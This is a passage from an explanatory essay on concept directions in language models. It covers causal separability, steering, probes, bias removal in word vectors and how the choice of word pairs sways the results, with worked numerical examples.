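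Other words have no counterpart. "Pope" has no common female form, and "table" in English has no gender to change. In their 2026 paper, Park, Nief and colleagues treat words like "table" and "friend" as neutral, but the square has no position for them.

Capitalisation has similar gaps. German nouns always start with a capital letter, so the cell for a lower-case German noun contains only a misspelling. Park and colleagues found that the capitalisation direction overlapped with all the language directions except French to Spanish, and they suggest that different capitalisation rules may be the reason. The model's vocabulary also creates gaps, such as the missing token for "princess".

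It is therefore safer to say that two concepts are separable for a particular set of words. Park and colleagues do this in practice, because they measure directions only on words that form pairs. But a steering vector shifts the score of every token in the vocabulary, including words that are not part of any square.

### Independence, right angles and disentanglement

Causal separability differs from statistical independence because it depends on which combinations of two concepts are possible, not on how often they occur. Park and colleagues accept that separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text. They assume independence only for words drawn at random from the vocabulary, where a rare token is as likely to be drawn as a common one. Knowing that such a word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Separability doesn't guarantee this, because a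 vocabulary could contain "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", which cover all four combinations, and then another hundred French words for men.

Causal separability alone doesn't make two concepts' directions orthogonal, meaning at right angles. Angles between output vectors depend on the choice of axes, which the model's probabilities don't determine. Park and colleagues therefore look for what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that is defined to put separable concepts at right angles.

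In practice they compute it from the covariance matrix C of the output vectors, a table of how strongly each two of the 4,096 coordinates vary together across the vocabulary:

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = γ̄_Wᵀ C⁻¹ γ̄_Z.

Their assumptions allow a family of such formulas, and they say they have no principle for choosing among them. With this formula, most pairs of the 27 concepts had values near zero. The exceptions were mainly pairs of related concepts, such as the verb forms.

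As a further check, they gave each of the 32,000 tokens a score for gender and a score for language. The scores were uncorrelated, while the scores for two verb concepts were correlated. However, this is the same measurement in another form. The scores use the context directions C⁻¹γ̄_W and C⁻¹γ̄_Z, so their covariance across the vocabulary is

γ̄_Wᵀ C⁻¹ C C⁻¹ γ̄_Z = γ̄_Wᵀ C⁻¹ γ̄_Z,

which is the inner product again. The number that Park and colleagues call causal therefore measures a correlation within the vocabulary. Whether the concepts can be combined freely doesn't enter the calculation.

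Values near zero are weak evidence because random vectors produce them too. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/n. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is therefore only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that rescaling by the covariance matrix makes almost all vectors almost orthogonal, and Lee and colleagues conclude that such findings weakened the evidence from orthogonality.

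Marinov and colleagues accept this point and look instead at which directions are not at right angles. They find that the overlaps between language directions match known similarities between the languages, a pattern that chance would not explain.

The last property is disentanglement, which Higgins and colleagues defined in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) in terms of the ways the world can change. For example, an object might move sideways, move up or down, or change colour. A representation is disentangled with respect to these changes if it splits into parts that each respond to one kind of change and stay fixed under all the others.

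For the four monarchs, the changes are swapping the gender and swapping the language. If a model's vectors for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" form a parallelogram, one part of each vector changes with gender and another with language, as the definition of disentanglement requires. If the model instead stored the words at four unrelated points, the representation would not be disentangled. The concepts would still be separable in Park and colleagues' sense, which depends only on which words exist, not on how a model stores them.

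### Changing gender but not capitalisation

Park and colleagues also tried to change one concept on its own in LLaMA-2, using the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which vary in gender and capitalisation. They had ChatGPT-4 write texts that should continue with "king", and kept the 15 for which "king" was also LLaMA-2's most likely next word. These included "Arthur was a legendary" and "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the".

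They then added the male-to-female vector to each context in increasing amounts. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily, while those of "King" against "king" did not change. The capitalisation vector raised the log-odds of "King" against "king" without changing those of "queen" against "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector had little effect on either. The theory predicts these results for separable concepts.

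The 15 contexts are not 15 separate tests, though. By the rule for any two tokens, adding a vector v to a context changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" by

v · (γ(King) − γ(king)),

which doesn't depend on the context. The change has to be the same in all 15 cases. It also equals the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference vector from "king" to "King", because Park and colleagues compute v from the gender direction using C⁻¹. The result for "King" is thus another inner product near zero, and most random vectors would also have left the odds almost unchanged. The rise of "queen" is more informative, since a random vector would be unlikely to cause it.

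The two ratios also leave out the rest of the vocabulary. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the five most likely tokens before the intervention were "king", "monarch", "member", "her" and "person". After the largest push, they were "woman", "queen", "female", "her" and "member". If the intervention had only moved probability from each male word to its female counterpart, "queen" would have replaced "king" at the top and "monarch" would probably have stayed second. Instead, "monarch" dropped out of the top five and "woman" ranked above "queen". After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "leader" dropped out of the top five and "wife" entered it. The vector seems to have made the predicted words less related to ruling, as well as more female.

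### Side effects in whole texts

Steering usually aims to change whole texts, not the odds between two words. The effect on a whole text is harder to measure because language models choose words partly at random, so a steered model could produce a different text even if the steering had no effect. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by using the same random numbers before and after the intervention.

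The method relies on another way of drawing a token from the softmax. The model adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, the model picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

In the three-word model from earlier, "king" has a score of 1.0, "queen" 0.5 and "table" −1.0. If the random numbers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the totals are 1.2, 0.9 and −0.9, so the word is "king". Adding (0, 1) to the context raises the score of "queen" to 1.5. With the same random numbers its total is 1.9, so the counterfactual word is "queen". If the random number for "king" had been 1.2, its total would have been 2.2 and the word would have stayed "king".

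The random numbers behind an existing sentence are unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues draw a set that could have produced it. With these numbers, the word that appeared at each position has the highest total. They then run the altered model with the same numbers. Other ways of drawing words give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so the result depends partly on which one they use.

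They applied the method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. For gender, they used 15,000 pairs of biographies of male and female professors to find a transformation that makes the internal vectors of the men's biographies resemble those of the women's. They applied this transformation in the 16th layer. They also edited facts in GPT2-XL, such as changing the Louvre's location to Rome. To look for side effects, they had each original model continue the first five words of each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, then generated the counterfactuals. Few of these sentences concern the Louvre or gender, so a precise intervention should leave most of them unchanged.

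The factual edits came closest, changing 10–15% of the text. Ravfogel and colleagues also print five randomly chosen examples for each intervention. In GPT2-XL, the Louvre edit changed one of the five examples. The gender steering changed all five in both GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b. In one LLaMA3-8b example, it changed the location of a moth species from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

The biographies changed in similar ways. In one, steering moved a professor from the education department at a university in Chicago to a microbiology department in San Francisco, but he remained "he". None of the five printed GPT2-XL biographies had a female pronoun after steering, and one changed from "she" to "he". These few examples suggest that steering had many side effects and often failed to produce the intended change.

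Unlike Park and colleagues' steering, this steering comes from biographies that differ in much more than gender, and it acts on a middle layer, where the theorems about the last layer do not apply. But when Marinov and colleagues used Park and colleagues' method in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it also gave only limited control over the text that the models wrote, although it shifted the log-odds of the target words as expected.

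Generating a whole text also magnifies small effects. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one is chosen, and every later word then follows from a different context. The professor's new department therefore doesn't prove that the steering contained anything about departments.

Even a perfect gender vector could have such effects. Once the model has written "she", it continues with whatever tends to follow in biographies of women, which may include a different department. This is a legitimate result of the intervention under the usual rules for counterfactuals, but it would mean that gender and department are not separable by Marinov and colleagues' definition.

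## Concepts that are correlated but can still be varied independently

Most nurses in ordinary English text are women, but a writer can change a nurse's gender without changing the occupation. Gender and occupation therefore meet Park and colleagues' condition for causal separability in at least some cases. For example, "waiter", "waitress", "actor" and "actress" cover all four combinations of two genders and two occupations. "Nurse" has no separate male and female forms, but phrases such as "male nurse" can specify the gender.

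Counting phrases can give a misleading picture of how gender and occupation are correlated. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) reports that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". Writers often leave out what readers would assume anyway, so someone who counted only these two phrases would conclude that most nurses are men. The word vector for "nurse" is still closer to female words than to male ones, because it also reflects the rest of the surrounding text.

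### A probe trained on correlated text

Suppose we invent 200 sentences, each about one person. They describe 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 90 of them men. The model's vector for each sentence has two numbers. The occupation number is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. The gender number should be 1 for women and −1 for men, but it is right for only 80% of the sentences because some give few clues to the person's gender.

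| Occupation | Gender number | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Nurse | −1 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Engineer | 1 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Engineer | −1 | 2 | 72 | 3% |

A linear probe for gender that treats its total as the log-odds that the person is a woman fits the table exactly with weights of 1.4 for the gender number and 2.2 for the occupation number. Occupation gets the larger weight even though the training labels concern only gender. The total is positive for every nurse and negative for every engineer, so the probe classifies all nurses as women and all engineers as men. This is correct for 180 of the 200 sentences but wrong for all 20 male nurses and female engineers. Classifying by the gender number alone would be correct for only 160 sentences, but these would include 16 of those 20.

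Suppose the output vectors of "he" and "she" are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Their difference is (2, 0), which gives no weight to occupation. Used as a probe, it would be less accurate overall than the trained one, but its prediction of gender would not depend on whether someone is a nurse.

Park and colleagues' example of French text that is mostly about men works the same way. "King" and "roi" both refer to a man, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the maleness that a probe for French might pick up.

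### When gender alone would be enough

Using occupation could improve the accuracy of the probe above, because the gender number was often wrong. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use occupation even when doing so cannot improve its accuracy. They assume that the vector splits neatly into features that change with the concept and features that do not, and that the first kind is enough to classify every training example correctly.

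Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin classifier, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, gives weight to the other features whenever those features also separate the examples nearest to the clean boundary. Ordinary logistic probes approach the max-margin solution if they train long enough on linearly separable data.

For example, suppose writers signal gender more strongly when it is unexpected, as the frequency of the phrase "male nurse" suggests. The gender number might then be 3 or −3 for people whose gender is unexpected and 1 or −1 for everyone else.

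| Person | Gender number | Occupation number | Distance from boundary, gender only | Distance from boundary, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Male engineer | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Female engineer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four people correctly. But the nearest examples are 1 away from the gender-only probe's boundary and 1.41 away from the equal-weight probe's, so max-margin training chooses equal weights. If a new sentence about a male nurse gives only a weak sign of his gender, such as (−0.5, 1), the gender-only probe classifies him as a man but the trained probe classifies him as a woman. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe has isolated the concept.

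### Drawing words evenly from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues' inner product depends on their assumption that separable concepts are independent among words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, though not in running text. In a uniform draw, "she" is as likely as any other word, however often it refers to nurses in text. Formally (Assumption 3.3), if W and Z are separable concepts with context directions λ̄_W and λ̄_Z, and γ is the output vector of the token drawn, then the scores λ̄_W · γ and λ̄_Z · γ are independent.

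According to a footnote, the proof requires only that the scores be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence. Suppose half the English words for people are neutral, like "friend", and none of the French words are, but male and female words are equally common within each language. Learning that a word is French then tells us that it has a gender but not which one, so language and gender are dependent but uncorrelated.

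Gender and occupation probably do not meet even the weaker condition among words for occupations. "Actress" is little problem because the vocabulary also contains "actor", but "midwife" has no common male counterpart, even though men can be midwives.

A more general problem is that the assumption concerns word scores, which depend on vectors the model learned from running text. "Nurse" doesn't specify a gender, but it can still have a female score if it mostly appears in sentences about women. Drawing every word with equal probability prevents common words from counting more than rare ones, but it doesn't remove the correlations already in each word's vector.

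These correlations could be strong among occupations and still barely affect the correlation across the whole vocabulary. Suppose 200 of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens are occupations, and their scores for gender and type of work are correlated at 0.8. If the other tokens' scores are uncorrelated but vary just as much, the correlation across the vocabulary is 200 × 0.8 / 32,000, or 0.005. The assumption would seem to hold even though it fails for occupations. Park and colleagues checked it for one separable pair, gender and language, and none of their 27 concepts is about occupations.

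### Removing the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far each of 327 occupations lies along the direction from "he" to "she" in word vectors trained on Google News. The occupations furthest toward "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest toward "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". They also asked ten people to judge whether each occupation is stereotypically male or female. The ranking from the word vectors and the ranking from these judgments had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order.

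They then tried to remove the stereotypes in three steps.

1. They took the difference vectors of ten pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, and calculated the single direction g that accounts for most of the variation among them.
2. They removed this direction from every word that is not gendered by definition, replacing its vector w with w − (w · g) g and rescaling the result to length 1.
3. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along g.

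Before the change, the vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and after it, with "physician". The share of the 150 best analogies for "she" and "he" that most human judges considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57%.

Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the pattern remained. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female and 500 most male words according to the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. When they clustered the words' vectors into two groups without using labels, the groups still matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original lean of 88.9% of 4,000 others. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words such as "she", but it was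 still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

For example, suppose the first number in a word's vector represents gender and the second represents the type of work. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.8, 0.6) and "engineer" at (−0.6, −0.8). Setting the first number to zero and rescaling each vector to length 1 gives (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Anyone who knows which jobs women usually do can still guess the removed gender value from the second number.

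Gonen and Goldberg's results could mean that the direction captured only part of what the vectors represent about gender, or that it captured gender well and what remained was information about occupations and other topics that correlate with gender. Their examples of strongly gendered words make the second explanation plausible. The female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", while the male ones include "rookie" and "training_camp", so a program could tell many of them apart by separating sport from clothing and childcare. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

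The difference matters less for fairness because, as Gonen and Goldberg point out, a program that sorts job applications could still favour men by relying on words that correlate with gender. It matters a great deal for defining a concept direction, because removing one of two separable concepts is supposed to leave the other in place.

Some later methods use probes instead of word pairs to find what to remove. One of them trains a probe for the unwanted concept, removes the probe's direction from all the vectors, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues tested it on classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so a correct method would have left them unchanged. One classifier recognised sentences that contain a number word, and the unwanted concept was sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it fell faster when the presence of a number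 word was more strongly correlated with sentence length. In real tweets where the author's gender was correlated with whether the tweet mentioned another user, removing gender cut the accuracy of a classifier for mentions to below 60%.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one run, where the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples, the classifier's predictions shifted by about 25% when sentence length was changed, even at the point where its accuracy had only begun to drop. The procedure had made the classifier depend on sentence length, the concept it was supposed to remove.

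### Breaking the correlation before measuring

These results also make it hard to define successful removal. Even if a method removes gender perfectly, the vectors still represent occupation, and a new probe can predict gender from occupation. If success required that no probe could predict gender, the correct solution would count as a failure.

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe an invented text in which 70% of the verbs are "goes", 30% are "walk", and "go" and "walks" never appear. Knowing whether a verb is singular or plural gives 0.88 bits of information. If we remove the singular/plural concept and keep only which verb it is, we still have all 0.88 bits, because the verb "to go" is always singular in this text and "to walk" is always plural. To get to zero bits, we would have to remove the verb's identity too.

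Their solution is to break the correlation before measuring. They split each context vector into a part that should contain the concept, h∥, and the remainder, h⊥. They then combine the parts at random, as if the two were independent:

q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥).

For the 200 sentences about nurses and engineers, this would mean pairing the gender number from one random sentence with the occupation number from another. Half of the nurses would then be women, so occupation would no longer help predict gender. If the supposed remainder still helped predict gender, the split would be wrong.

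Guerner and colleagues used this measure to evaluate LEACE, a leading method for removing concepts, in versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The concepts were singular and plural verbs in English, masculine and feminine adjectives in French, and opinions about the food, noise, service and ambiance in restaurant reviews. On average, LEACE removed 64% of the information about the concept from the remainder, and the part meant to contain the concept preserved 50% of that information. That part was only a single direction, but it also included about 23% of the other information about the next word.

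For the restaurant concepts, removal typically scored much lower on the ordinary measure than on the new one, so some of the apparent failure was probably due to correlation between the concepts.

The directions could also be used to change the models' output, at least for English verbs. Replacing the singular part of a context vector with a plural one made the model prefer the plural verb almost as reliably as the unmodified model preferred the correct verb. The same intervention failed for French adjectives, and Guerner and colleagues attribute this failure to the weaker French model.

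The measure's mixed vectors may not correspond to any real text, so a model's predictions from them may be less reliable. Optimising the measure directly also takes too much computation, because the exact calculation involves every possible context. Researchers can therefore use it to evaluate a direction they have already found, but not yet to find a better one.

### Raising the correlation step by step

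Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the correlation themselves. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They then selected sentences so that two values, such as positive sentiment and science, became increasingly correlated.

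The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same, and only the tools for finding concepts inside them were trained on the correlated sentences. Some of these tools were probes, which learn from labels. Others were sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to represent a model's internal vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is called a "feature" and ideally corresponds to one concept.

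The first test measured how closely the best feature for each concept tracked it on new sentences. Probes and one type of autoencoder remained fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5, but most methods got worse beyond that. The exception was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between the vectors of texts and remained stable until the correlation reached 1, when the data contain no examples that distinguish the two concepts. This is encouraging for methods based on differences, although probes tracked the concepts best overall.

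The second test was steering. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the most influence on it, set that feature to five times its highest normal value, and used probes in the last layer to measure the change in every concept. They define selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means the other changes add up to four times the intended one.

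| Type of autoencoder | Correlation in training sentences | Mean selectivity, Pythia-70M | Mean selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The side effects were about as large with a correlation of 0.1 as with 0.9, so correlation in the tools' training sentences can't be the main cause. They may come partly from correlations in the ordinary text that the language models had already learned from. The grammar may also contribute, since a phrase such as "the evil sorcerer" determines both the domain and the sentiment. It is unclear how far the numbers apply to normal text, because the experiments used only four concepts and very simple sentences.

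Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. But each feature still changed concepts it was not supposed to change. Even when two directions are at right angles, each may affect concepts other than its own.

### Unlikely combinations in images

Gender and occupation were easier to separate in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The prompt "a portrait of a mathematician" almost always produces a man. Wang and colleagues replaced the part of the score that represents sex with the corresponding part for "a person", and the model then generated both male and female mathematicians. It had learned a strong correlation between the two concepts, but its representation still allowed one to change without the other. Their paper shows only example images, though,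 and doesn't report how often the edit works.

Their test of unlikely combinations of style and subject concerns a similar problem. It paired each of seven styles with each of seven subjects, such as Gothic stained glass with a jazz concert, to make 49 combinations. Raters chose the edited images about three times as often as those from either rival method. Adding the whole score for the style may have done worse because that score also includes subjects that usually go with the style, such as plants with Victorian botanical illustration.

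Wang and colleagues chose combinations they expected to be rare, but did not measure how rare they are in the training data. They did not ask the raters to judge common combinations. The results therefore show that editing helps with unlikely images, but not that it helps more as the correlation gets stronger.

### Are pairs immune to correlation?

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels only what the two words share, and "he" and "she" do not appear equally often near "nurse" in the text the model learned their vectors from.

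Suppose "The nurse said that" continues with "she" nine times as often as with "he". A well-trained model then gives "she" log-odds of 2.2 against "he". By Park and colleagues' first theorem, using the word pair as a probe gives the context this same score. The probe therefore classifies the nurse as a woman, even though the text mentions only an occupation.

The model's vectors could produce this score, a dot product of 2.2, in two ways. If the difference vector is (2, 0) and the context vector is (1.1, 1), the pair differs only in gender, but the context already leans female. If the difference vector is (2, 2.2) and the context vector is (0, 1), the context is neutral, but the pair also differs in occupation. A change of axes turns one version into the other, so we can't tell from the model's probabilities whether the pair differs only in gender.

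Pairs have an advantage over ordinary probes, which learn their weights from a set of labelled examples and pick up whatever correlations that set contains. A pair's weights come from the model's own training, so a skewed set of labelled examples can't affect them. That training probably included many examples of male nurses. After "The nurse took off his coat, and then", a good model will favour "he", and the pair's score will reflect that. But if the training text itself is skewed, the pair's score can still reflect the skew when the context doesn't determine the concept. Language is probably less vulnerable to this than gender, since a few words are usually enough to tell whether a text is French.

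Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how well individual pairs distinguish gender from stereotypes. They asked people for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are male or female only by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". They then classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to.

| Pair | Accuracy on words gendered by definition | Accuracy on stereotyped words |
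|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |

The pair she/he identified stereotypes almost as well as it identified gender, and Mary/John identified stereotypes better than gender. We can't tell from this whether the stereotype is in the pair or in words such as "sewing". The example of "babysit" is more informative. It is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is larger than for other gender pairs. The vector for "babysit" is the same in every comparison, so the extra gap must come from the pair. Either the difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather" is longer than the differences for other pairs, or it includes something about who looks after children.

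## Whether real word pairs differ in only one concept

If "grandfather" and "grandmother" also differ in what they imply about who looks after children, the pair differs in more than gender. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that king/queen fits at least three concepts: male to female, words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", and one playing card to the next one down. The pair alone gives no reason to prefer the male-to-female reading.

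Adding more pairs rules out some of the alternatives. For example, adding man/woman to king/queen rules out a change of first letter from "k" to "q" and a change from one playing card to another. But king/queen, man/woman, actor/actress and he/she all go from a shorter word to a longer one, so they also fit a concept of short to long. Adding brother/sister would rule that out. In most English text, all five pairs also go from a more common word to a less common one. To rule out frequency, we would need a pair like widower/widow, where the female word is more common.

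A word's frequency can affect a model's output vectors, though its number of letters probably has little effect. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) cites earlier findings that, for older kinds of word vectors, the squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. If this also holds for output vectors, the difference between the vectors for "actor" and "actress" reflects how common the two words are as well as their gender. A direction defined by a list of word pairs captures whatever differences the pairs share, which may include more than the intended concept.

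### What else changes in the pairs

Many of the examples that Park and colleagues print for their 27 concepts have a second difference.

| Pair | Intended concept | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| bad, terrible | frequent to infrequent | "Terrible" is stronger |
| actor, actress | male to female | "Actress" is longer, less common and only for women, while "actor" can mean either sex |
| brief, long | small to big | "Brief" is about time, "long" about time or distance |
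| according, accordingly | adjective to -ly | "According" usually comes before "to", while "accordingly" means "therefore" |
| always, Always | lower to upper case | "Always" mostly appears at the start of a sentence |
| ami, Freund | French to German | "Freund" has a capital letter |
| année, año | French to Spanish | "Année" is feminine, "año" masculine |
| bus, seats | thing to part | "Seats" is plural |
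| ant, black | thing to colour | Almost everything |

How much a second difference matters depends on how many of the concept's pairs have it. French and Spanish nouns with a common origin usually have the same gender, so the gender difference in année/año is probably an exception. The capital letter in "Freund" recurs in every pair with a German noun. If the rarer synonym is often the stronger word, as with "terrible", the direction for frequency also includes intensity.

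The last pair has a more basic problem, since no change in a single two-valued concept turns "ant" into "black". Coal is black too, so "black" would have to be the counterpart of many unrelated words. Yet Park and colleagues found that the thing-to-colour pairs were clearly more aligned with each other than random word pairs were. Of their 27 concepts, only thing-to-part failed this test. The colour pairs probably share the step from nouns to colour words, which is a real regularity but does not make them counterfactual pairs.

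Splitting words into tokens adds another difference between paired words. The French words "bas" and "est" are single tokens in LLaMA-2, but the model also uses them to begin "basalt" and "estuary". The output vector for "est" therefore reflects English words as well as the French one. Park and colleagues say that they could not correct for this and that it adds a lot of noise. The effect may be more systematic than noise, because about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, so many short French tokens may also be pieces of English words. The direction from English to French would then include a shift from whole words to word fragments.

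Other researchers have started to use these pairs as a standard. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) used Park and colleagues' word pairs to evaluate four types of sparse autoencoder, because suitable sentence pairs are hard to write. They trained a classifier on the pairs for each concept and measured how strongly the autoencoder's best feature correlated with the classifier's predictions. They treat a correlation of 1 as perfect recovery, and the average was below 0.8 for all four types. But if the pairs for frequency also differ in intensity, the classifier may use both. If it does, an autoencoder that correctly separated the two would score lower than one that mixed them.

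### What averaging can remove

We can write the difference vector of pair number i as the sum of three parts:

dᵢ = t + c + eᵢ

The target part t represents the intended concept. The shared confound c is an off-target difference that all the pairs have in common, such as the capital letter in German nouns. The noise eᵢ is peculiar to the pair, such as the other uses of "est", and averages out to zero over many pairs. The average of n difference vectors is then

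t + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

More pairs make the last term smaller, but t and c stay the same.

For example, suppose that the target part has length 1, the shared confound has length 0.5 and the noise in each pair has length 2. Suppose also that all of these are at right angles, including the noise of different pairs. By Pythagoras' theorem, the n noise vectors add up to a vector of length 2√n, so their average has length 2/√n. The cosine similarity between the average difference vector and the target is then

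1 / √(1² + 0.5² + 2²/n).

| Number of pairs | Cosine with the target | Cosine if there were no shared confound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 63 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Park and colleagues had 4 pairs for possessives, 11 for gender and 63 for plurals. In this example, noise causes most of the error with 4 pairs, so adding pairs would help a lot. The shared confound causes most of the error with 63 pairs. Even with unlimited pairs, the cosine never exceeds 0.89, and steering with the average changes the confound half as much as the target.

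The shared confound also makes the pairs look more consistent. In this example, the difference vectors of any two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.20 without the confound. Someone comparing two lists of pairs and choosing the one with the more similar difference vectors would therefore choose the list with the confound.

With real pairs, we observe only the sum of the three parts. To measure the confound, we need other pairs that don't share it.

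### How the choice of words changes the result

Researchers who measure social bias in word vectors have the most experience with this problem, because they also represent concepts by short lists of words. A common method, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures whether some words are closer than others to a list of, say, male or female words.

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that changing the gender words can reverse the test's result. "Door" came out as significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they used "man" and "woman". With "boyish" and "girlish", the result was inconclusive. They chose the words to get these results, so the examples show that reversals are possible but not how common they are. They also point out that when the test compares only two words, its effect size is always 2 or −2, the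 most extreme values it can take. This is because the effect size is the gap between the two words' scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the gap.

They also found that word frequency can skew WEAT, which uses cosine similarity and so divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 1 and a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman". If the vectors for "man" and "woman" have lengths 5 and 4, the cosine similarities are 0.4 and 0.5, so the neutral word looks more associated with "woman". Since length depends on frequency, the test is fair only if both gender words are equally common.

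To avoid this, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the dot product of a word's vector with a gender pair's difference vector scaled to length 1. They argued that using king/queen instead of man/woman would barely change the measure if the two pairs had roughly the same difference vector. Real pairs often do not meet this condition.

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this measure and three others on word vectors trained on Google News. They used ten standard gender pairs, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, to classify 320 professions as male or female. Two of the four measures are equivalent when they use a single pair, so there are three sets of results. An agreement of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

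| Measure | Agreement between the ten pairs | Changes of pair that moved the score by more than one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure | 0.42 | 66% |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure, and WEAT's | 0.45 | 69% |
| Share of female and male words among a word's neighbours | 0.29 | 71% |

With Ethayarajh and colleagues' measure, "surgeon" is male when the word pair is she/he but female when it is woman/man. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same gender for all ten pairs. Most changes of pair also had a large effect on the score, so the disagreement can't be dismissed as small changes reversing the sign for professions that were close to neutral. Even capitalising a pair made a difference. On one measure, the agreement between gal/guy and Gal/Guy was only 0.03, perhaps because "Guy" is also a name.

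Zhang and colleagues also attribute the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" to the high similarity between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman" moves the vector only a short distance, so the result is a word that was already close to "computer programmer". If they are right, this example reveals little about stereotypes in either the word pair or the profession.

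Differences between pairs also limit what removing a direction can achieve. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing the man/woman difference from a word makes it neutral with respect to that pair. The proof does not cover policeman/policewoman, whose difference vector may point in a different direction. They suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still sort words by gender after the removal.

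In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined how researchers choose such words. They collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias and found that 7 of the papers reused lists from earlier work. Some of the lists had confounds. A list of unpleasant things included "cancer", which may come up more often in texts about some groups than others. Another list, meant to represent domestic work, included "mom", so any comparison between domestic work and gender would be partly circular.

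They then trained word vectors on several small collections of text, resampling each collection 20 times to see how much the results varied by chance. In one test, they compared six published lists of female words with a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but widely varying results in reviews of history books and biographies. A scholar comparing how negatively each genre portrays women could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the list.

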